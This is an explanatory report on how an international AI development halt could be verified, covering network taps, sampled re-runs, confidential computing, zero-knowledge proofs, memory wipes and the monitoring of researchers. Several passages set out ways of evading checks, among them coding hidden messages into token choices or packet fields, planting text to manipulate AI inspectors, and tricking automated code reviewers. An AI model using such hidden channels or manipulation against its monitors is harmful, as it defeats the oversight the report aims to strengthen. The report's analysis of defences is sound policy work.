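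The verifier has reason to suspect the prover's traffic. Internet messages carry technical fields, such as sequence numbers, that are random for security reasons, and a prover could replace the random values with coded information. The gateway therefore overwrites these fields with new random numbers. Whoever supplied those numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides produce them jointly. Each side chooses a string of bits and commits to it, and then both reveal their strings. The device then writes a 1 wherever the strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The result is random as long as either side chose its string at random.

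Nobody has built the whole device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Re-running a sample

To check compliance, the verifier picks some of the stored hashes at random, possibly months later. The prover must then feed the original data behind those hashes into a sealed facility inside its own data centre, together with the model's weights and software settings. The computers there hash the data again to confirm that it is the original. They then run the declared model on the recorded prompt to see whether it produces the recorded answer. Finally, they check whether the job followed the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list and whether the job was inference or training.

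The facility releases only a verdict, in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. If nothing is wrong, the verdict might just repeat the hashes the facility checked. If there is a problem, it could also identify the suspicious hashes.

The hard part is deciding whose computers should do this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a data centre that both sides trust could take years of collaboration, because any company in the supply chain might have planted a back door in the chips. Cankaya's design doesn't need a jointly trusted data centre. At least three computers, from separate supply chains, process the same data in parallel. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Nothing leaves the facility unless their verdicts match. A rigged machine on the prover's side cannot approve a violation, because the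 verifier's machine would disagree. If the verifier's machine were rigged to leak a secret, its output would not match the others' and would be blocked.

Re-running a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complex for anyone to check fully. Cankaya would therefore pair each powerful chip with a much simpler computer that its owner can trust. The simple computer gives the chip the prompt but not the recorded answer, so a rigged chip cannot fake a match. The simple computer then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one.

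Baker and colleagues also suggest a safeguard in which people the prover trusts manage an "outer room" around the analysis equipment and physically block any means of communication. Someone could bribe these people, but a company with secret data already runs that risk with its own staff.

| Step | What the verifier relies on | What the prover relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the traffic | Guards and inspections to ensure that no cable bypasses the taps | Glass splitters, and a building where the taps have no other way to transmit |
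| Sending the hashes | Its own hashing processor, and a copy of what the prover's relay sends on | Its own relay, and a copy of everything the processor sends |
| Choosing the sample | Its own random choice, and the hashes it has stored | A one-way link that lets requests in and nothing out |
| Re-running the jobs | Its own computer in the facility | Its own computer, and the walls and guards around the facility |
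| Releasing the verdict | A copy of what the prover's relay sends on | Its own relay, and the rule that all the computers must agree |

Neither side has to trust a chip from the other, but both have to trust the glass components, which they can inspect, and the physical security of the site. Cankaya lists installation and the power supply as unsolved problems, since either could give someone a chance to tamper.

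The sealed facility is more like the old information barrier than like the bubble detectors, because its computers read everything in the sample, including customers' data, and the prover's secrets are safe only if the facility stays secure. Its main improvement over the barrier is that two rivals no longer have to trust the same device.

### How many records must the verifier check?

The verifier can re-run only a small part of a data centre's work, but a small part can be enough. If a fraction f of the records break the rules, each random check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an innocent one. The probability that n checks all do so is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one violation is

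1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of records that break the rules | Records checked | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 95% |
| One in a million | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| One in a million | 3 million | 95% |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records. Cankaya estimates that 200,000 AI chips would handle about 17 billion requests a day. Five thousand checks would cover only one in 3.4 million of those requests, but would almost certainly expose a prover who broke the rules in one request out of a thousand. Very rare violations take many more checks to find. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of requests that break the rules.

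How rare a violation the verifier must be able to catch depends on what the prover could do with it. One request in a million would be 17,000 requests a day on Cankaya's fleet, a trivial amount of chatting. Training is a better test. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, would be about 0.16% of that. If it made up the same share of the records, 5,000 checks spread over the ninety days would miss it about once in 3,000 attempts. The verifier would need around 190,000 checks, or 2,100 a day, to have a 95% chance of catching a run of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which the draft's reporting duty begins.

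These calculations assume that forbidden work leaves records in proportion to the computing it uses, and that the verifier recognises every violation it sees. A prover would try to make both assumptions false, for example by running a job that sends almost nothing past the taps. Cankaya's design therefore includes resource accounting, in which the verifier compares the declared work with what the chips could have done in that time. If the verifier recognised only half the violations it saw, it would need about twice as many checks.

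False alarms are a bigger difficulty. If the equipment wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, three million checks would produce about 30 false alarms. If one record in a million really broke the rules, the checks would also flag about three real violations, which inspectors could not at first tell apart from the false alarms. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A cheat could dismiss a real violation as a malfunction, while a verifier that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya proposes that the two sides test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. Cankaya does not specify those investigations in the draft, although the deterrent depends on them.

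One advantage of sampling for the verifier is that a government that cheats secretly has to escape detection every time, while the verifier has to catch it only once. Under a rule that Cankaya borrows from cryptography, a government is deterred from cheating secretly when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. But if a government believed that cheating would bring it superintelligence before anyone else, the gain could be so large that even a 95% chance of detection might not deter it.

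### Trusted execution environments and zero-knowledge proofs

Two other methods could replace some or all of this machinery. One is confidential computing, which hides a program's data from the machine's owner by running the program in a sealed area of the chip called a trusted execution environment. The chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a statement of which program is running. In principle, a chip could certify that it was running an approved model, so nobody would have to re-run anything.

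Nvidia already sells the technology on its two main recent generations of AI chips, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). It is also fast, because the chip does its calculations as normal and loses time mainly by encrypting data on the way in and out. Tests on single H100s in 2024 found a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model queries. However, the largest models have weights that take up several terabytes and need many chips, and *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions are typically not practical for them. Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* reports that clusters of AI chips lack efficient ways to check the signed statements and manage the keys, secure connections between chips, and protection for the chips' memory.

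Trust is a more serious obstacle than speed, because the manufacturer would often belong to the other side, and anyone with its keys could forge a statement. The chip's owner can also attack it physically. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) describes such attacks on the protections that Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell. A bank that rents chips from a cloud company may accept the risk, because it doesn't expect the company to take the hardware apart. But under a treaty, the suspected cheat would own the chips and have years to work on them. Tamper-resistant enclosures and constant surveillance would help, but much of the security would then depend on guards again.

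Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust. The prover publishes a commitment to its model, then produces a mathematical proof that this model turned a particular input into a particular output. It does this by turning each step of the calculation into an equation and proving that it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations, without revealing those numbers. The verifier can check the proof on its own computer, which never handles the prover's secrets, so no sealed facility is needed.

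These proofs are still extremely slow to produce. Cankaya relies on a 2024 measurement of a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself takes about half a second, so the proof took well over a thousand times as long. In a 2026 test on very small models, proving the chip's exact arithmetic took more than a million times as long as running the model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

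Sampling makes the delay much less important, because the prover needs to prove only the records that the verifier picks. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 chips can produce almost 11,000. If all of these proofs succeed, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. Those 100 chips would be 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to need about ten times as much computation, so the same guarantee would require 1,000 chips. That estimate is extrapolated from much smaller models, but even if it were too low by a factor of ten, 5% of the fleet would be enough.

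Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for verifying how much computing went into a frontier model's training. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, replace the full proof with a method that takes less computation. The prover commits to a record of the calculation's intermediate steps, then reveals randomly chosen parts of it. In tests on Llama-2-7B, a small language model, this avoided the minutes of computation that a full proof takes.

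| Method | Whom or what the two sides must trust | Current cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples in a sealed facility | Glass components, guards, and each side's own computer | One extra run per sampled record, plus the taps and the facility | Prototypes of some parts; no complete system |
| Trusted execution environments | The chip's manufacturer, its keys, and protection against physical attack | Under 7% for most queries on a single chip in 2024 | On sale, but not yet practical for the largest models |
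| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics, and software that applies it correctly | From over a thousand to over a million times the original calculation, for each record proved | Works on small and medium-sized models |

A zero-knowledge proof about one job doesn't show what the other chips were doing, so the verifier would still need taps to check that the prover had declared everything. The proofs also work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips use rounded decimals, so the two calculations can give slightly different answers. Most proof systems for AI hide a model's weights but make its architecture public, which companies may not accept. Cankaya therefore keeps the sealed facility as the main plan, with proofs as a possible replacement once they mature. That order seems right for an agreement that has to start soon. Trusted execution environments could serve as an extra layer, or be used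 inside one country where everyone accepts the manufacturer.

### Hidden channels

A prover that ran a forbidden job would still have to get the results out of the data centre. The largest known gap in the Secure Gateway Device's defences is the text that the AI models produce. AI chips round off their calculations, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add numbers, so a re-run may choose a different word from the original. A verifier that tolerates such differences gives the prover some freedom to choose words that carry a coded message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this freedom at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, it adds up to

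200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in under three days. This is the worst case, in which the whole data centre runs at full capacity and the prover controls every output.

The designers propose making the calculations exactly repeatable, so that the verifier doesn't have to tolerate any differences. The prover would record the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip handled together, and the re-run would add the numbers in the same order. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes a frontier model's output repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. Critics reply that every piece of software has to produce repeatable results and that any update could stop it from doing so. The objection is stronger for training, where each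 step depends on all the earlier ones, than for inference, where repeatable results are already common and where Cankaya would start.

Other channels are much narrower. The prover could fake hardware failures and encode information in when each answer breaks off, but Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Signals could also leave by radio or through power lines. Cankaya proposes suppressing these with filters and jammers, and thinks holding them below a few thousand bits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

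### Inputs the verifier cannot vouch for

Traffic into the data centre is harder to control than traffic out of it. Users can type anything, so a tap cannot distinguish a customer's question from data for a secret job. Cankaya and colleagues leave incoming messages unrestricted for now. They suggest that software could reword prompts without changing their meaning, though this might make the service worse. They rely mainly on the fact that secret work is of little use if its results cannot get out.

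Re-running recorded computations does not expose a covert project when the results are legal. The project could ask an approved model for millions of worked solutions and use them to train a new model on hidden chips. Every record would pass the re-run, because the approved model really did give those answers. To stop this, the verifier would have to check what people use AI for, which raises concerns about the privacy of their conversations.

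A re-run also confirms only that the declared program produced the recorded output. Someone still has to decide whether the program is allowed, and a prover could disguise training code as something else. The verifier can check known models against an approved list. For anything new, Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could read the evidence inside the sealed facility. In one existing protocol, the inspector can answer only true, false, unsure or error, so its answers reveal very little. But a prover could plant text in the evidence to manipulate the inspector, and nobody has shown that AI inspectors can reliably resist this. The verifier can at least keep the old hashes and repeat the checks later with better software, so a cheat would have to fool future inspectors as well.

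### Leaks from the re-run facility

Inside the sealed facility, the danger is reversed, because a computer that the verifier controls handles the prover's secrets. A leak of 1,000 bits a second would be too slow to steal a large model, since copying a trillion parameters at one byte each would take about 250 years. But the same leak could reveal a one-page description of a new training method, about 24,000 bits, in 24 seconds, and a sentence from a user's private conversation in less than a second.

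Cankaya accepts that even a few bits could matter here, but notes that the facility might be as small as three racks, so the prover could guard it far more strictly than a whole data centre. The verifier's computer could still leak one bit at a time by deliberately giving a wrong verdict, which would stop the facility from releasing a result. The two sides would agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if the computer exceeded it. Cankaya leaves open whether to build a facility in every data centre, which would keep the data on site but give each side more places to guard, or a shared facility, which would be easier to guard but would require moving the data.

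### Wiping the memory

The taps cannot detect a forbidden model that stays inside a rack, which is one reason Plan A includes periodic memory wipes. The prover has to show that it has kept nothing, even though the verifier doesn't trust the hardware.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes how Amodo tested a method called proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends a random starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate a long series of values that fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for values from random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer. A machine that has kept other data in some of that space won't have the right value there, and will have to recalculate it. Amodo's processor can perform about 40,900 steps of the calculation in the time allowed, and the method ensures that replacing a missing value takes at least 65,536, so the answer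 would arrive too late. The prover has to fill all the connected memory at once, or it could move the secret data from one device to another as the wipe proceeded.

Amodo has not yet wiped a whole rack. The 24-hour figure is projected from a test on a single one-terabyte drive, which started fast but slowed to an average of about 160 megabytes a second. At that speed, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in one of Nvidia's GB200 systems would take about a day. The 43-minute figure without drives is also an estimate. It is scaled up from results on H200 chips and covers only one of the trays in a GB200 rack.

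It is also unclear how much data would survive. Amodo expects wiping to leave less than one gigabyte, mainly the minimal software that the machine needs to carry out the process. An outside reading of Amodo's estimates gives a much larger figure, over 100 terabytes per rack. It includes the spare capacity inside storage drives, which a computer can't normally reach but a prover could use by rewriting the drive's internal software.

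Keeping the drives out of the racks would largely avoid both problems. Amodo also plans to test whether writing to several drives in parallel would be faster, and it still has to work out how to wipe the network switches, which have their own memory. A daily wipe that took 43 minutes would use up about 3% of a tray's working time, while one that took 24 hours would leave the tray no time to work.

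## How would AI researchers and their employers be monitored?

Taps, meters and memory wipes only work on machines that somebody has declared or found. A few people with a small cluster can develop a new training method, so enforcing the MIRI draft's research ban would require monitoring the researchers themselves.

### How much computing a new idea needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, it estimates how much computation the original experiments took and how fast the hardware was. About half would have been possible with eight H100s, which fit in a single server and are half of what the MIRI draft would let anyone own without monitoring.

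The inventors of the transformer trained all the models for their paper on one machine with eight older chips, using about 4 × 10^19 operations in total. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation could do the same work in three and a half hours. Scher and colleagues think authorities could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

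Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the inventors used more computing than the figures show. But researchers under a cap would probably learn to use less. The number of operations behind a typical innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which would be easier to notice.

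There is also evidence that small-scale ideas matter less than their number suggests. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping if computing power stops growing. But it also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have them. Under a freeze, they would look for methods suited to small runs.

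The transformer fits both accounts, since it took little compute to invent but brought the largest gains at large scale. A freeze probably couldn't stop somebody from inventing its successor on a single server. The freeze would have a better chance of stopping them from using the new design, because that takes more chips and usually more people.

### Who would be watched

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a research ban. Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft, but this paper leaves open which research to ban. The list is meant to cover secret government projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups who continue despite the ban. Five of the mechanisms, such as teaching researchers the rules, would help prevent violations rather than detect them.

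| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared companies and researchers | 12 | Resident auditors, code review, monitoring software, review of plans and papers |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training code, training data and prompts |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for model weights and algorithms |

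The number of people monitored would depend on whom the authorities chose to include. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named by six developers, then roughly doubled the total to allow for companies that publish no such lists. The people who matter most may number only in the hundreds, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and tens of millions know the basics of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

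Most of these people would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because investors would withdraw and few researchers would risk prison. Scher has no data to support this guess and calls it speculative and sensitive to how credible the enforcement is. If there were 5,000 researchers before the ban, the equivalent of 50 to 500 would still be working full time. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors, so the remaining group could be as large as a leading laboratory's team. They would be much less dangerous if they were scattered academics with few chips. But a criminal ban does little to deter a government's own secret project, because its staff would be following orders.

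### Whistleblowers

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding secret projects. Agencies would look for suspicious hiring or chip rentals, and whistleblowers would report hidden chips, banned research or false declarations. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers who are contractors or suppliers as well as employees, cancel any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting, and offer asylum to them and their families.

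The usual model for rewarding whistleblowers is the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. When a tip leads to penalties above $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since Congress created the programme in 2010.

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, tested whether the rewards discourage fraud. Some companies already faced similar rewards under state laws, so the federal programme should have affected them less than other companies. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports the result as a 12% to 22% fall in the likelihood of fraud. A reduction of that size is worthwhile for investors, but it would give little assurance under a treaty that a single project could defeat.

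A reward programme also attracts many useless tips. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. The SEC paid just over $60 million to 48 whistleblowers that year and turned down 275 claimants. It had awarded $600 million two years earlier, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

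One whistleblower described in the SEC's report substantially advanced an investigation but received nothing, because the agency had not yet collected any money. A treaty would constantly face this problem, since a government that hides an AI project is unlikely to pay a fine. The treaty's members would have to set up a separate fund for rewards. Scher and colleagues mention cash rewards only as an option, because governments might object to rivals paying their citizens to inform on them.

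The Soviet biological weapons programme was a much harder test than corporate fraud. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the Soviet Union, and then Russia, broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades. About 70,000 people worked on the programme, yet its full size became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that even managers in Biopreparat, the programme's supposedly civilian branch, were not cleared to know about decisions at the top.

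This is strong evidence against the idea that a project with hundreds of staff would soon leak. In the treaty's defence, the convention had no inspectors, and Soviet scientists had no safe way to report anything. But a government could give a secret AI project the same advantages by keeping its staff away from foreign inspectors.

*Protected Speech* (Levi, 2004) argues that whistleblowing works best in the countries that cause the least concern. The technician Mordechai Vanunu revealed Israel's nuclear programme and spent nearly two decades in prison for it, but Levi writes that in North Korea he would never have had the chance to speak. Levi adds that refugee law can deny protection to scientists from illegal weapons programmes because they have themselves broken international law. He proposes that treaties oblige every member to allow free interviews and to admit a quota of whistleblowers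 with their families. A 1992 American law set a partial precedent by offering up to 750 visas to weapons scientists from the former Soviet Union.

Baker and colleagues suggest a way to reach employees who are under surveillance. Each government would regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the verifier. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had talked. Employees would check their own government's declarations about their work on a computer whose screen the minders could not see. Someone who knew of no violation might still notice that a declaration was false. But a government could leave a secret project's staff off the list, or choose people loyal enough to lie.

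### Interviews and lie detectors

Inspectors could also question researchers directly, including those who did the banned work before the halt. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Under the MIRI draft, an official from the researcher's own country could sit in to prevent misconduct, though this would probably discourage frank answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that interviews would be effective, while Baker and colleagues are less optimistic.

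Iraq is a discouraging precedent because an honest denial is of little use to a verifier who is already convinced that the other side is cheating. Before the 2003 war, the United Nations demanded that Saddam Hussein let inspectors question his weapons scientists and not intimidate the scientists' families. Levi recounts that the United States complained that inspectors never got proper access, while others thought the scientists weren't saying what Washington wanted to hear. Search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion.

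Scher suggests adding polygraphs and funding research into better lie detection. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, but a 2003 National Research Council review did not find the tests reliable for screening. Scher replies that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

Lie detector results would be hard to rely on because cheats would be rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 researchers work on a secret project, and a test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag 8 cheats and 999 innocent researchers. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Their position seems the stronger one, since any secret police could use an accurate test, and a poor test would mostly cast suspicion on innocent people.

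### Search warrants and surprise inspections

Researchers write things down, so searching their offices, files and computers could produce firmer evidence than interviewing them. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant. This would make it harder for a government to protect its own people from searches, or for a foreign power to use searches to look for secrets.

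The closest precedent is again the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so we can't tell whether a government that was violating the treaty would let inspectors in.

The MIRI draft would give inspectors access to a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. While the inspectors waited, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches should stop anyone from driving away with racks of chips, but a researcher inside could erase a laptop in minutes.

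A more serious flaw is that the Executive Council would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own territory. Scher's international judge would be an improvement if both countries accepted the judge's authority.

### Inside the declared companies

Companies with the skills to do banned research, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. The verification authorities might place full-time auditors in their offices, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

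The nuclear inspectors show that a business can operate with officials permanently on site, but those officials can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. The damage had been growing for years, and the resident inspectors had not caught it. An auditor in an AI company would have the harder job of recognising a forbidden idea in somebody's code.

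Software on work devices could record which programs researchers use and which files they move. Many companies and government agencies already monitor their staff this way, though no outside inspectors oversee it. A determined researcher could avoid the software by working on a second laptop at home. Scher's stricter option is to make people in sensitive jobs work in secure rooms without personal devices, as intelligence staff do.

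For declared companies, Scher prefers automated review. An AI would read all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, but report only violations, such as a program containing a new training algorithm. This would protect trade secrets better than a human auditor could. Similar tools already check code for bugs, but programmers usually want those tools to succeed, whereas some might try to hide code from this reviewer or trick it into approving something. A signed record of every change to the code would make hiding code harder, but the reviewer could still be tricked, as could AI inspectors in a data centre.

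The same kind of review could cover training runs on monitored chips. Researchers who secretly found a better algorithm on a small cluster would want to use it on a large one, where inspectors could check the training code for methods that were unknown before the freeze. Scher considers this check especially valuable, and it fits the evidence that many ideas help only at scale. It would not catch a government that had hidden enough chips to do the large run itself.

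Researchers in sensitive fields might also have to register their plans in advance and submit papers before publication. Ethics boards and drug regulators already review research on people, often slowly. Scher thinks automation could speed up the review of AI research but admits that it is hard to predict where research will lead. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make it harder for someone who skipped it to plead ignorance.

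Most precedents for controlling publication come from American national security law. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block patents and forbid inventors to disclose their work, and officials have used it on hundreds of inventions in cryptography. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech, and a ban on publishing AI research would probably raise the question again.

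Governments could also make it easier for researchers to obey a halt. The MIRI draft would track where people with relevant skills work, and it cites the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. By 1999 the center was supporting 17,800 scientists with grants of about $400 to $700 a month, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Iran was reportedly offering biological weapons experts up to $5,000. A few accepted, but the mass departure Western governments had feared did not happen, partly because most scientists did not want to leave home. Similar grants for AI researchers would have to be far larger, given what they earn.

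### Scientific freedom and repression

The MIRI draft would exempt research on particular applications, but the line between an application and a general advance is unclear, and the agreement's technical body could move it. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues raise the idea of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If such penalties were possible, many scientists would drop legal projects that were close to the line.

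Supporters of restrictions can answer that scientists have accepted limits before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. However, the biologists wrote the rules themselves and could name the experiments that worried them. AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is close, and many would see a ban as imposed on them.

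Repression is the graver danger, because the authorities would have a list of tens of thousands of skilled people and legal grounds to question them, read their work and intercept their messages. A government could use these powers against a dissident who happened to know machine learning, or accuse an inconvenient laboratory of banned research. Scher acknowledges this and argues that some mechanisms are much easier to misuse than others. Sting operations, intercepts and lie detectors are far riskier than whistleblower channels, which give employees a way to expose the powerful, or automated code review, which can keep most information from human inspectors.

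An agreement could start with the milder methods and adopt more intrusive ones only with the safeguards discussed in a later section. But mild methods work best on companies that mostly intend to comply. A secret project is a reason to use intrusive methods, and a government can always claim to suspect one.

### When AI systems do the research

As AI systems do more of the research, there will be fewer people to monitor. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to GPT-4, each of whom could have reported a violation. An automated project might need only a few managers, plus the staff who build and maintain the data centre, so whistleblowing and interviews would be much less useful.

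AIs that do research would also be harder to find than human researchers, because anyone with the weights can copy a model, and smaller models run on consumer hardware. Monitoring them would raise fewer moral and legal objections, because inspectors could read everything an AI wrote without invading a human researcher's private life. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AIs that do engineering work to refuse banned tasks and report whoever asked for them. A cheating government could train this behaviour away, but it would need people to do that, and one of them might reveal it.

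Scher would prefer to stop developers from making such systems. An agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score poorly on tests of AI research. But evaluators can't currently prove that a model lacks an ability, and a freeze signed now would have to deal with the capable models that already exist.

Governments could tighten security around those models' weights, although Scher doubts that companies can keep out a well-resourced state. They could also restrict chips to running approved models, or check prompts for banned research. These controls would work only on chips that inspectors had already found. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban. Automation makes them more dangerous, because a hidden cluster could then run the AI systems doing the research as well as their experiments.

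## Would enforcement have to reach personal computers?

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they can find, and most are findable because advanced AI still takes thousands of them. Critics of a halt expect that if researchers keep learning to do more with less computation, the smallest cluster of concern will shrink from one that fills a warehouse to one that fits in a room, and then on a desk. A government enforcing the halt would then have to know what people were running at home. On this view, a long halt ends in mass surveillance whatever its designers intend, because each year of progress makes the previous year's monitoring inadequate.

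The MIRI draft accepts much of this reasoning. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". They conclude that governments should stop the trend early, while critics think governments should not begin enforcing a halt at all.

### How fast the limit would shrink

The draft relies on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. The limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters would then have to fall to about 0.6 of a chip to give the same protection as at the start. If the limit stayed at 16, a training run that would initially have taken those chips five years would take about 67 days.

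The limits on training runs would have to fall too. To block the same abilities after three years, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10^22. A little over a year later, it would have to drop to 10^22, the draft's reporting threshold. The draft mentions cutting the cluster limit to eight chips if necessary, but at a threefold yearly rate this would offset less than eight months of progress.

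Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least computation that any model released between 2023 and 2025 had needed to reach each level of ability. This minimum typically fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Allowing for other evidence, the paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

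The table applies these rates to the 16-chip limit. The last column shows how long the limit would take to fall to a fifth of an H100, roughly the speed of the best gaming graphics card on sale in 2025.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Equivalent limit after three years | Time for 16 H100s to do the original five-year run | Years until one gaming card exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 2 chips | 7 months | 6 |
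| 3-fold (the 2024 estimate) | 0.6 of a chip | 67 days | 4 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 0.016 of a chip | 43 hours | 2 |
| 20-fold (MIRI's expectation) | 0.002 of a chip | 5 hours | 1.5 |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 0.0001 of a chip | 21 minutes | 1 |

These dates show when the original protection would have worn off. They are not forecasts of superintelligence on a gaming computer, because the draft's ceiling includes a safety margin of unknown size.

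These rates are uncertain. The estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used and benchmarks go out of date within a few years. It is also unclear what the estimates measure. Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to better training data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it was trained to imitate, using 3% of the training computation. This kind of copying brings a small model close to the larger one, but it does not produce a model better than the best that already exists. Since a freeze leaves existing models in use, such progress would mostly spread abilities that the agreement already allows.

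Algorithmic gains may also depend on scale. One estimate is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested the main innovations on small models and surveyed the rest, but could find gains of less than a hundredfold. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the compute limit would take more than ten years to fall to what a gaming card can supply.

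That would badly weaken the case for an inevitable slide into surveillance, but "small" here means experiments of up to about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the draft's ceiling. Epoch AI calculates that the same results imply a rate of about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, and those results leave out most of the gains from data and post-training. A freeze would probably also push researchers towards methods suited to small runs, so two- or threefold a year seems a reasonable low estimate if research continues, and tenfold is entirely possible.

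### Banning the research

Supporters of a halt reply that the decline is not inevitable, because people cause it and governments could stop most of those people. The draft would do this by restricting research, which would be hard to enforce for the reasons given in the previous section.

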